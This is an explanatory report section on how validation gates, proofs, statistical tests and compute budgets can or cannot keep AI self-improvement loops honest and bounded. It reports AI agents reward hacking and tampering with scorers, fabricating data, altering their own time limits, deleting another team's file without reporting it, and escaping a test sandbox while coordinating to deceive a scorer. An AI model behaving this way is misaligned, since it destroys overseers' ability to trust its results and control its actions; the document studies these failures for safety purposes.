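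There is also little evidence that the systems had run out of improvements. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the Darwin Gödel Machine would have kept improving in a longer run. Some GPT-3.5 runs of the Self-Taught Optimizer got stuck because they selected an improver that returned its input unchanged. But this was a failure of the improver, since GPT-4 improved the same kind of program.

AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer on about 75% of the more than 50 mathematical problems it tackled. Novikov and colleagues think many of those answers are already the best possible, so AlphaEvolve probably did reach the limit on some problems. But a scoring function can compare two answers without showing whether a better one exists. For example, AlphaEvolve matched the record for multiplying two 3 × 3 matrices, which takes 23 multiplications, but nobody knew whether 22 would be enough.

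Stopping at a perfect score would not have been reliable either. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's side experiment, that rule would have ended the run with agent 114, which had cheated, as the winner. An early scoring function for the Self-Taught Optimizer was similarly flawed, reporting an accuracy of more than 1,000% when a program returned its predictions in an unexpected format.

In one version of the Self-Taught Optimizer, GPT-4 wrote a rule that ended a search after three attempts without improvement. The rule applied to the search within a round and did not change the number of rounds.

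It is hard to choose how many failed rounds should end a run. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) reports a 13-round run that edited the software around a small language model, with two proposals per round. The gate rejected both proposals in rounds 4, 5 and 12. In later tests, the edits from rounds 6, 8 and 13 were among the most important. A rule to stop after two failed rounds in a row would have ended the run after round 5, before any of these edits.

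## What a validation test can guarantee

A gate is *sound* if it accepts only improvements and *complete* if it accepts every improvement. Either property is easy to get alone, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and a gate that accepts everything is complete. A perfect gate would have both, so every accepted change would raise the true score and drift could not happen. If it rejected every available change, people would know that none of them was an improvement and the loop had nothing left to find.

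Moser and colleagues prove that no automatic gate that always finishes can be both sound and complete for all programs. Their proof resembles Turing's proof that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will finish.

### A program that makes any gate wrong

The proof uses a simple true score. A program scores 1 if it finishes and prints 1, and 0 if it does anything else, including running forever. The current program, P, prints 0, so any program that prints 1 is an improvement. The gate reads P and a proposed replacement, and always answers "accept" or "reject".

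For any such gate, somebody could write a replacement, Q, that works as follows:

1. Q runs the gate on P and Q, which gives the gate's verdict on Q itself.
2. If the verdict is "accept", Q prints 0.
3. If the verdict is "reject", Q prints 1.

If the gate accepts Q, then Q prints 0 and is no better than P, so the gate is not sound. If the gate rejects Q, then Q prints 1 and is an improvement, so the gate is not complete. The gate always either accepts or rejects, so it must misclassify Q.

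Q can give the gate a copy of itself by rebuilding its own text from a template with a gap and an instruction to fill the gap with the template. Q therefore doesn't have to store a full copy of its text inside itself, which would make the text endless. The American logician Stephen Kleene proved that, for any computation, a program can be written that rebuilds its own text.

The proof works for any score that depends only on what a program does, as long as some program scores higher than another. Suppose the shop's current routine loses duplicate order numbers. Q would then run the owner's gate on itself, lose duplicates if the gate accepts it, and sort correctly if the gate rejects it.

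A gate that sometimes ran forever could avoid the contradiction, because Q would never get a verdict and so would print nothing. But the owner would never get a verdict on Q either.

### Search, randomness and secrecy

Designers could require less than a verdict on every proposal and ask the gate only to find one real improvement in a list, or return "none" if there isn't one. Moser and colleagues prove that this is also impossible, even if the gate can read the code that generates the list. In their example, the first proposal is a program like Q, and all the others are copies of P. This version of Q prints 0 if the gate picks it and 1 if it does not. If the gate picks Q, then Q is no better than P. If the gate returns anything else, then Q is the only improvement on the list and the gate has missed it. An answer of "none" therefore does not always mean that the loop has run out of improvements.

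Randomness does not help. Suppose a gate flips coins as it runs and, for any proposal, gives the right answer at least two thirds of the time. If it flips ten coins, there are 1,024 possible sequences. An ordinary program could run the gate on every sequence and take the majority answer, which would always be right. That program would be a perfect gate that uses no coins, which the first proof rules out.

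Secrecy helps in practice but does not restore the guarantee. A system that cannot see the gate's code cannot deliberately write Q, but Q still exists. The system may also learn to predict the gate's decisions from past ones or from a reviewer's comments. Moser and colleagues call secrecy "a defense against a specific attacker, not a repair of the guarantee". Changing the gate after each use does not help either, because some program defeats each version. Several AI reviewers working together have the same weakness as one, since a single larger program could do everything they do.

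### Checking within fixed limits

The gate can provide both guarantees if it has fixed limits on the number of proposals, the time to generate each one and the time to test it. It can then try the proposals in turn and return the first that beats the current version on the time-limited test. This search always finishes, and it returns only a proposal that raises the proxy score. If any of the proposals would raise that score, the search will find one, provided that each proposal arrives in time.

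The time limit also prevents Q from working. Suppose every program has one minute to print its answer. To find out the gate's verdict, Q would have to run the gate, which would spend up to a minute testing Q. Q could not finish this within its own minute, so it would time out and score 0.

The limits can vary from round to round, as long as the gate sets them before it starts testing. A budget therefore both ends the loop and allows a guarantee about each accepted change that no automatic gate can give for programs in general.

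This guarantee covers only the proxy score, which here measures what a program does before time runs out. The true score may depend on what happens later.

### How the true score can fall in every round

Moser and colleagues give an example in which a gate makes no mistakes about the proxy score and the system still gets worse. Suppose the true score is the number of tasks, out of six, that a program gets right, however long it takes. The gate allows ten seconds per task. The original program gets all six right but takes 11 seconds over each, so its proxy score is 0. Each update then makes one task instant and breaks another:

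| Version | Right within ten seconds | Right, but too slow | Wrong | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After update 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After update 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After update 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The gate accepts all three updates because each one raises the proxy score. No program in the example contains code to trick the gate or even refers to it. The gate stops measuring before the slow answers arrive, so it cannot detect their loss. If the designers have no use for an answer that takes 11 seconds, however, the proxy score measured what they cared about and the system improved.

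If the designers do care about the slow answers, they can find the problem by testing again with more time. With 20 seconds per task, the four versions score 6, 5, 4 and 3. Moser and colleagues recommend a short limit in each round and an occasional re-test with a longer one. The longer limit has to allow enough time for the slow answers. If they took 25 seconds, the 20-second test would miss them too. Nobody yet knows how fast drift could grow in a system that adapted to the re-testing schedule. Keeping old versions also helps, because the last version in this example gets only three tasks right.

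### When the score depends on luck

Real test scores also vary by chance. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) measured the resulting damage in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*. They had AI agents revise their own instructions, memory and tools, and tested the agents on reading questions and programming tasks. One gate accepted any change that scored higher than the current version. On average, 46% of the changes it accepted made the agent worse. A second gate, which required stronger statistical evidence, reduced this to less than 3%. The largest fall from an earlier peak averaged about five percentage points with the simple gate and 0.05 with the statistical one.

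The designers of the statistical gate set a limit on the proportion of accepted changes that may be unacceptably bad, and the gate keeps the expected proportion below it. The guarantee depends on an assumption about how much the agent benefits from repeated use of the same test examples. The designers also choose how large a loss to tolerate. If they tolerate losses of less than one point per change, 20 accepted changes could lower the true score by almost 20 points without breaking the guarantee.

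*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter standard by limiting the chance that a gate will *ever* accept a change that is not an improvement. If the designers set this limit at 5%, they could, for example, allow the first test a 2.5% chance of error, the second 0.83% and the third 0.42%. Test number k gets 5% divided by k(k+1). These shares never add up to more than 5%, however many tests there are.

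As the allowance shrinks, the gate needs more evidence. For one simple test, Wu and colleagues show that this many examples is enough:

n > (2/μ²) · (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²

Here μ is the size of the real gain, α is the chance of error allowed for this test, and β is the acceptable chance of missing the gain. To detect a gain of two percentage points 90% of the time, the first test requires about 59,000 examples and the fiftieth test requires about 116,000. Halving the gain quadruples both numbers. As a loop's gains get smaller, a strict gate may stop accepting changes because detecting the gains would require too many examples, even though real improvements remain.

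The guarantee also requires that the system cannot edit the gate, the test data or the record of how much of the error allowance the gate has used. Restarting the system must not reset that record, because the gate could then use the full 5% allowance again after every restart.

A system can also raise its score by becoming flexible enough to fit almost anything. For example, a program that uses a formula with 20 adjustable terms to label points on a line as positive or negative can match any labels on 20 different points, even random ones, and still be useless at predicting the label of a twenty-first. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) prove that a system that can keep making itself more flexible without limit may lose the ability to learn tasks it could have learned before. They propose a gate that accepts a change only if it improves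 the score on separate data by a minimum amount and keeps the system's flexibility below a cap based on the amount of training data. The proof assumes that the data keep coming from the same source, which is doubtful for a system whose work keeps changing.

Errors are more serious when a bad change could be dangerous. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, considers a gate that separates safe changes from unsafe ones using measurements on which the two groups overlap. Suppose the groups differ by one standard deviation on average, and the gate must accept no more than one unsafe change in expectation over the whole run, even if every proposal is unsafe. Scrivens's formula then gives these limits:

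| Number of proposals | Largest share of safe changes the gate can accept | Number accepted if every proposal is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.2% | 9 |
| 10,000 | 0.33% | 33 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0087% | 87 |

The gate has to get stricter as the loop runs, until improvement almost stops. A gate that accepts only changes it can prove safe avoids this problem because its risk does not build up. Scrivens tested one on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. It accepted only changes small enough for a mathematical bound to rule out harm, which were about 35% of the safe changes. The bound relied partly on estimates, and the method keeps the system close to a version already known to be safe.

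### Changing only after a proof

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) applies the same idea to improvement itself. A Gödel machine starts with a program that does its job and a second program that searches for proofs. Its designers also give it axioms, which are statements it may use without proof. These describe its hardware, its initial software, its surroundings and the reward it should maximise. The machine searches for a new program and a proof that switching to it now would bring a higher expected reward than carrying on unchanged. When it finds both, it switches. The new program can replace everything, including the proof searcher.

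"Carrying on unchanged" includes the possibility of finding an even better program later, so the proof also shows that switching now is better than waiting. Some proofs should be easy. For example, the machine might prove that doubling the speed of part of its searcher is worth the moment it takes to install the change.

This test is sound if the axioms are true. But if the designers describe the reward or the environment incorrectly, the system can find a valid proof in favour of a harmful change.

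The gate cannot approve every effective self-improvement. The logician Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that if a set of axioms is consistent, strong enough for arithmetic, and can be listed by a computer, some true statements cannot be proved from them. Schmidhuber writes that the machine therefore "must ignore those self-improvements whose effectiveness it cannot prove".

Moser and colleagues show that a gate of this kind misses infinitely many improvements. In their simple scoring system, a proof that Q is better than P must show that P scores 0, and P may score 0 because it runs forever. A computer can list every provable improvement by working through all possible proofs, but it can't list every real improvement, because no computer can list every program that runs forever. Some real improvements therefore can't be proved. There must be infinitely many of these, because if there were finitely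 many, adding them to the list of provable improvements would give the complete list that no computer can produce.

Schmidhuber replies that people cannot do much about unprovable improvements either. This is not very convincing, because people often adopt changes that they have tested but not proved, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does. His reply to results that cover unlimited possibilities is better. He says that a real machine has a limited life and meets a limited number of events. For such a machine, the main difficulty may be finding proofs quickly enough.

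Running out of provable improvements does not stop a Gödel machine. It keeps its current program and goes on searching.

### Trusting a successor's proofs

A machine that replaces its own proof searcher has to decide whether to trust the new one. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve the construction of similar agents, which can in turn approve others, and found a problem now called the *Löbian obstacle*.

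Suppose agent A acts only when it can prove that an action is safe. It considers building agent B, which thinks faster but follows the same rule and uses the same axioms. A cannot check all of B's future actions in advance without doing B's thinking itself, so it needs a general argument:

1. B will take an action only if it has proved that the action is safe.
2. Whatever B proves is true.
3. Therefore every action B takes will be safe.

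The difficulty is in step 2. Because B uses the same axioms, A would have to prove that everything provable from its own axioms is true. By a theorem the mathematician Martin Löb published in 1955, A can prove "if I can prove X, then X is true" only when it can already prove X. If A could prove that sentence for every X, it could prove everything, including 0 = 1. So if A's axioms are consistent, A cannot approve B, even though B's reasoning is as reliable as its own. Limiting the length of proofs does not easily solve this, because a version of the theorem also applies to reasoners with limited time and memory.

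An agent could approve a successor that used weaker axioms, since it can use stronger axioms to prove that weaker ones are reliable. But the next successor would need weaker axioms still. An agent whose axioms were ten levels above the weakest could therefore start a chain of at most ten successors. This would build a limit into self-improvement, but each generation would be able to prove less than the one before.

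*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) points out that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and credits Stuart Armstrong with the observation. The paper sketches proofs that some such agents would never strictly prefer to modify themselves. The proofs need strong assumptions, such as that an agent's rewards depend only on what it does, not on how it thinks. The paper itself calls one of its assumptions "bold and unjustifiable".

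Löb's theorem shows that a system cannot always certify a successor just because the successor reasons in the same way. This does not prevent today's AI agents from building successors, because they do not wait for proofs before they act. Majumdar (2026) similarly concludes in *The Relativity of AGI* that no program, including the system itself, can soundly and completely certify that a system is generally intelligent. An instruction to halt on becoming generally intelligent would therefore depend on a test that sometimes gives the wrong answer.

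### Building AI systems that always halt

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers build AI systems from parts that are certain to finish. A gate can then run a proposed program and look at the result. Q could not be such a program, because Q would run the gate, the gate would run Q, and neither would finish.

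Most neural networks already finish each calculation, because they do a fixed number of additions and multiplications. If the length of the input is also fixed, a checker could in principle try every possible input. But even 40 characters of text, at eight bits each, allow more possible inputs than there are atoms in the observable universe. If the input can be any length, a program that always finishes could still misbehave on an input longer than any the checker has tried.

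Developers could instead check each output as the system produces it and replace any that fails with a harmless one. This avoids testing every possible input. The method still needs a check that can recognise a bad output, and Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining one is the main difficulty.

Agents are harder to limit than single answers from a language model. Each answer has a maximum length, but an agent program can call the model repeatedly. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that limits the number of steps for the whole system, and a time penalty that eventually exceeds any possible reward. If the largest reward is 100 points, and the penalty starts at one point and doubles every hour, continuing beyond seven hours is never worthwhile. The penalty works only if the system pursues the reward minus the penalty, but a counter works regardless, provided the system cannot change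 it.

The improvement loop may run forever even if every version of the AI halts, so the counter has to cover the whole series of versions. Melo and colleagues also note that a system that always halts is easier to check in principle but not necessarily aligned, since it could do something terrible before it halts.

### Worst cases and human reviewers

The impossibility results show that every automatic gate fails on some program, but that program may never arise in practice. The tools Cook and colleagues describe are useful even though they sometimes answer "unknown". A gate that rejects any change it cannot verify can likewise be sound and still let many improvements through.

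Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their first theorem nearly restates Rice's theorem. In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no program can answer a non-trivial yes-or-no question about program behaviour correctly for every program. Moser and colleagues add a recipe for a program that defeats any given gate, a proof that searching is no easier, and a set of limits that restores the guarantees. They also checked their three main theorems in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step of a proof.

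It is less clear how well their model describes real AI systems. Q has to predict the gate's verdict perfectly. A real system would probably predict it correctly only some of the time, but it could still exploit the gate whenever it did. The six-task example applies more directly, because its true score falls without any prediction.

The theorems do not cover a gate that consults a person, because such a gate is not a program that always finishes. Moser and colleagues take this as a reason to base some decisions on judgements from outside the loop, but it does not show that human judgement is reliable. If a program could reproduce a reviewer's decisions, the theorems would apply to the reviewer too. Human reviewers also miss ordinary bugs, as Anthropic's engineers did. In the six-task example, a reviewer who looked only at the proxy score would approve all three updates. To catch the decline,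 the reviewer would have to ask what happens after ten seconds.

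## How validation tests hold up as systems grow more capable

Every automatic validation test gives the wrong result for some programs, but a shop owner or an AI company needs to know how often its own test will be wrong. That depends mostly on what kind of evidence the test uses and whether that evidence stays informative as systems get better at passing tests.

### From proof checkers to self-assessment

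Chen and colleagues rank the signals a gate can use, from the most reliable to the least. Any of them could check a new version of the shop's sorting routine:

| Signal | How it would check the routine | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verifier | A proof checker confirms a proof that the routine sorts every possible list correctly | Somebody has to define "correctly" |
| Execution feedback | The computer runs the routine on the 1,000 stored lists | The routine may fail on other lists |
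| Learned judge | A language model reads the code and grades it | The judge makes mistakes, and a system can learn to exploit them |
| Self-assessment | The model that wrote the routine reports how sure it is | A model can be sure and wrong |

A proof checker confirms only the exact claim people give it. If the owner asked for a proof that the output is always in ascending order, the checklist method that loses duplicates would pass, and so would a routine that always returned an empty list. The claim also has to state that every number appears as often in the output as it did in the original.

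Learned judges are useful but biased. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which language models agreed with human graders about 80% of the time, but tended to favour longer answers and their own writing. Other work in their survey found that optimising a system hard enough against a learned judge causes drift, in which the system's true quality peaks and then falls. Self-assessment has a worse problem, because if training rewards confidence, the model gets more reward for a mistake it is 95% sure of than for a right answer it is 60% sure of.

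The strongest self-improvement in the survey comes from systems near the top of this ranking, though Chen and colleagues call this a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. Mathematics and programming have the strongest checks, but self-improvement may also be easier in these subjects for other reasons, such as an endless supply of practice problems.

The Mirror Loop experiment described in the survey gives more direct evidence. Researchers had models from three companies criticise and revise their own work for ten rounds, with no outside feedback. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, as the models increasingly reworded what they had already written. A single outside check in the third round was enough to raise it again. However, the experiment measured only how much the work changed, so it does not show whether the work improved.

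The most reliable validation signals cover the fewest tasks. A model can produce an assessment of any work, including research plans that a proof checker cannot grade, but its assessments are less reliable. As companies automate more of their research, they will have to rely more on these weaker signals unless they can make the remaining tasks checkable.

### Passing the test without doing the task

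In *reward hacking*, an AI system satisfies the checks on a task while defeating the task's purpose, as an agent did in the Darwin Gödel Machine's side experiment. The security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often this happens. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios.

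*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes scenarios covering 11 environments. Gray Swan runs each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary to reach the goal. In one case, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

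Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most often, in 62.8% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra least often, in 0.8%. The most capable models did not cheat the most. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least, including Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1%. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and the newer Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, which suggests that a developer can make a model both more capable and less prone to cheating. The estimates are imprecise, though, and the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

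Even a low rate of cheating can do a lot of damage in an improvement loop, because the validation test selects for high scores. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 changes, cheats in 0.8% of them, and makes real improvements in 2% of its honest attempts. If every cheat passes the test, the loop accepts 8 cheats and about 20 real improvements. Later, real improvements become harder to find and only 0.5% of honest attempts succeed, so the loop accepts 8 cheats and about 5 real improvements. Most of the accepted changes are now cheats, even though the system cheats at the same rate as before.

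The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that more capable models could also do more harm by cheating, even if they cheat at the same rate. It used an AI monitor to look for cheating in records of its tests, and it treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, one model raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out anyway.

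Faisal reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

Developers train their models to cheat less, but *Training a misaligned reward seeker* acknowledges that the industry "lacks a general solution to this problem". For that study, researchers deliberately trained a large model on many flawed tasks, and it learned to exploit the flaws. Faisal writes that models trained this way went on to misbehave more seriously.

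Agents may also invent results when they can't get real ones. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) gave seven models 33 research tasks in which the only honest response was to admit failure. One task was to analyse a file of sensor readings that contained only column headings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported loading 2,400 rows, gave average vibration and temperature figures, and drew up a maintenance schedule for machines that did not appear in the file.

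Of the 231 runs, 34.2% produced unreliable work. Human graders classed 15.6% of all runs as misconduct, and the other unreliable runs had different flaws, such as using invented data but disclosing it. Every task was designed to elicit such failures, so these rates don't apply to ordinary research. The number of misconduct cases ranged from one for Claude to 12 for Kimi, a Chinese model, and did not closely follow capability.

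When Yang and colleagues changed the instructions so that they no longer pressured the models to complete the task, undisclosed fabrication fell from 20.6% to 3.2%. The models still made up data just as often, but they were more likely to admit it. Those admissions help only if somebody reads them, and a gate that just compares scores would treat an invented result like any other.

### When models outgrow a test

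A test *saturates* when the best systems score close to its maximum. If one version solves 495 of 500 tasks and the next solves 498, the difference could easily be luck. Saturation is a particular problem for safety tests, because a test can rule out a dangerous ability only while models fail it. A model that passes could be just above the level the test requires or far beyond it.

URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) summarises METR's assessment of four AI companies early that year. METR measures agents by how long the tasks they can complete would take a person. Its tests had saturated at a little over two days, so they could not reliably measure ability beyond that. On hard tasks, 16% of the agents' successes involved cheating. The same test could therefore underrate a model whose ability exceeds the test's range and overrate one that cheats.

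Models can also find the answers to public tests. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which test it was taking, found the encrypted answers online and decoded them. METR found that the same model tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of another test, MirrorCode.

Developers report tests like these in *system cards*, the safety documents they publish with new models. In the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that the model had saturated most of its automated tests of AI research. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff to judge whether the model could replace a junior researcher. In a risk report that month, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in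 the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this claim.

OpenAI still uses scored tests. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) includes a section of evaluations for what the company calls "High" self-improvement capability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also discusses OpenAI's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the kind of combined score that METR used at Anthropic. An index can remain useful longer than its individual tests because its maintainers can add harder ones.

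Staff judgement has therefore become more important, though it has not replaced scored tests everywhere. It has no maximum score, and staff can consider messy work that tests leave out. But programmers can overestimate how much AI helps them, and employees have a stake in their company's products. Opinions of one model are also hard to compare with opinions of another from a year earlier, when expectations were different.

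### What reviewers do not see

A reviewer can also approve bad work because the evidence against it is outside the material they review. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system called ResearchArena to study this in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* They gave three AI agents 13 computer science topics and three attempts at each. The agents chose their own research questions, ran experiments and wrote 117 papers.

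An AI reviewer first scored each paper from 0 to 10 based only on its text. The average human submission to ICLR, a major machine learning conference, scored 5.42 on this scale. The three agents then reviewed all the papers with read-only access to the code and experimental logs. Finally, the researchers checked the papers.

| Agent | Score from the text alone | Score with code and logs | Papers that did not match their code or results | Papers with false references |
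|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 36% |
| Codex | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 8% |
| Kimi Code | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 72% |

The average Claude Code paper was as good as the average human submission when judged by its text. Claude Code's lead over Codex almost disappeared when the code and logs were also available. Some papers reported comparisons that the agent never ran, or numbers that did not match its experiments. Many others did not include enough testing to support their conclusions. The researchers judged that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference.

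Access to the code may not explain the whole fall in scores, because the two rounds also used different reviewers. The text-only reviewer was not very discerning, scoring accepted human-written papers only 0.25 points higher on average than rejected ones, while human reviewers scored them 1.52 points higher. The agents used models from early 2026, so newer models may do better. But if a more capable agent writes more convincing papers without running better experiments, a reviewer who sees only the text will be easier to mislead.

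People who review AI companies can face a similar problem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the company's models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, partly because they were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and the expected harm from known misalignment was low. In October, METR published an outside assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

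The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Models can sometimes recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave elsewhere.

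Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They based it only on the internal version of Anthropic's report, which contained examples missing from the public version. These examples made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Seeing more of the evidence also lowered the reviewers' opinion in ResearchArena. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it, but did neither.

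The review's main reason for rating the risk low was that the models were too weak to cause a catastrophe. That reason will not last if the models keep improving. A company will then need evidence about the safeguards or the model's alignment, which is where METR found the case weakest.

### Where checking can keep up

Proof checkers have worked well on very large AI-generated proofs. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, and it was 17 million lines of Lean. No person could read all of that, but a computer could check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its main mathematics library, certified it as correct the next day.

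A proof checker can still check proofs written by a more capable AI because it applies the same small set of rules to every step. The AI may write a longer or stranger proof, but it can't make an invalid step valid. People still have to confirm that the theorem means what they think it means, but that is much easier than reading the proof and doesn't get harder as the AI becomes more capable.

Proof checkers also find errors that people have missed. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced that its AI agents had produced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. The work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

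Proof checkers could reliably validate some changes in AI research. For example, one could confirm that a faster version of a program always gives the same results as the old one, but not that a new set of training examples will make a model better at writing software, because people can find that out only by experiment.

AI can also help check work that has no formal proof. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems with easy opportunities to cheat, such as editing the files that contained the tests. A language model acting as judge was highly effective at spotting clear cases, and extra hidden tests added little. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) instead plants shortcuts in its tasks so that software can automatically detect when an agent takes one, on the grounds that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable. Both methods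 work best on cheating that is obvious or anticipated, and a more capable agent may find subtler ways to cheat.

Better records could help with the problem that ResearchArena found. *Beyond the Text* (2026) presents software that checks whether the claims in an AI-written paper match its code. A paper can pass this check and still be wrong if the experiment was badly designed. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) proposes replacing the traditional paper with a structured package that an agent can run, containing code, results and research decisions. Software would check the objective parts, leaving human reviewers more time for questions of judgement.

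### Research decisions without a checker

Many of those questions concern which research to do. Chen and colleagues point out that how research is carried out can often be checked, since code either runs or does not and benchmarks give scores, but there is no comparable check on the choice of research direction.

Part of that choice is judging whether a proposed project is sound. Researchers can at least test how well AI does this by comparing its verdicts with those of experts. SoundnessBench did so with 1,099 proposals based on conference submissions that human reviewers had already scored. All twelve models tested tended to be too optimistic, and the researchers concluded that none was reliable enough to screen proposals alone.

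It is harder to test whether an AI can come up with the right questions, or notice that a question is no longer worth asking. Chen and colleagues describe a failure called *frame lock-in*, in which a loop has an accurate gate but keeps pursuing an objective that no longer matters. The shop's program could go on saving milliseconds long after deliveries had become the real cause of delays. Its test scores would not reveal this because they measure only sorting.

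Records of earlier failed attempts can make frame lock-in worse. In experiments that the survey describes, these records sped up agents' work but could also discourage a capable agent from trying something outside the approach that earlier agents had taken.

A correct result can also come with a faulty explanation. In another study in the survey, agents tried to rediscover the laws of simulated physical systems. Some reached the right answer while defending an explanation that their own data contradicted. Their work would have passed a test that checked only the answer, and the mistake could have misled whoever chose the next experiment.

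Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether a good score means the model is safer or has just learned to do well on the benchmark. An improvement loop can therefore have an excellent test of programming ability but only a weak test of whether the system it produces will remain under human control.

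## Limits on computing power and time

To apply a budget for computing power or time, someone only has to count what the system has used, without judging whether it has improved or will stay under human control. The count might cover one night's run of a shop's sorting program or a whole company's research.

### Ending a single run

Under Chen and colleagues' definition, every agent runs until it meets a stopping condition. The simplest is a limit on rounds, hours, money or tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Each gives the loop a quantity that decreases, as Turing's method requires. An agent limited to 50 rounds will stop after 50, whether it is doing useless work or close to a breakthrough.

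Each type of limit leaves something out. A limit on rounds won't stop a run if one round never finishes. A limit on tokens may leave most of the work uncounted, since an agent can write a one-line command that trains another model for a week. A limit on hours ends the run on time, but a system that runs 1,000 copies of itself can do 1,000 hours of work in each hour.

A spending limit can cover both computing power and time, as long as somebody pays for them. But it guarantees that the loop will end only if every round of self-improvement has a minimum cost. Suppose the budget is $1,000, the first round costs $20, and the system makes each round half as expensive as the last. The total never exceeds $40, so the loop could continue forever without using up the budget. With a minimum charge of one cent per round, the loop must end within 100,000 rounds. A developer who wants to be sure can set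 several limits and stop the run when it reaches any of them.

Limits on computing power and time are reliable only if the system cannot change them. The Self-Taught Optimizer tended to select programs that ignored their limits because those programs scored better. The AI Scientist, a 2024 system that automates machine learning research, altered its own time limit in some runs. Later systems have put more of the controls out of their agents' reach. The Darwin Gödel Machine kept the rules of the search outside the code that its agents could edit, and Amazon's A-Evolve-Training gave its agents a constitution they could read but not change.

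A limit is safest when it is enforced by something that does not need the agent's cooperation. An operating system can shut down a program after two hours whatever the program is doing, and a cloud provider can cut off an account that has used up its allowance. An agent could still get round these limits by breaking into the operating system or finding another account to use. Preventing this is a computer security problem, which gets harder as agents get better at hacking. The OpenAI agents that escaped their test environment in July 2026 were already good enough to defeat one set of barriers.

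A budget also ends only the run it applies to, and people can approve another run. AI companies have been approving them on a growing scale. According to *Data Insights*, a series of short analyses by Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, the value of the coding-agent work that OpenAI's researchers use has recently doubled about every month. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

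### What the same cap buys later

Governments or companies might cap the computing power available to AI research for years at a time, but research output also depends on algorithms. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the same computing power can do 27 times as much after three years. To keep the cap as strict as it was at the start, whoever set it would have to cut it to 1/27 of its original level.

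Tripling is only an illustration, and recent prices suggest a faster change. Epoch AI reports that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 per year, depending on the level. Even at the slowest rate, a fixed sum of money would buy 729 times as much after three years. Anthropic's agents used about $18,000 of computing on their week-long safety project, which would cost about $25 three years later if the whole cost fell ninefold each year.

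The fall in price reflects cheaper chips and competition between sellers as well as better algorithms, so a cap on the number of calculations should weaken more slowly than a cap on spending. The top of the range, a 900-fold fall each year, is a poor basis for a forecast because it would make a model 810,000 times cheaper in two years. Even so, Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes an analysis that found AI of equal ability is getting cheaper faster than any earlier transformative technology did.

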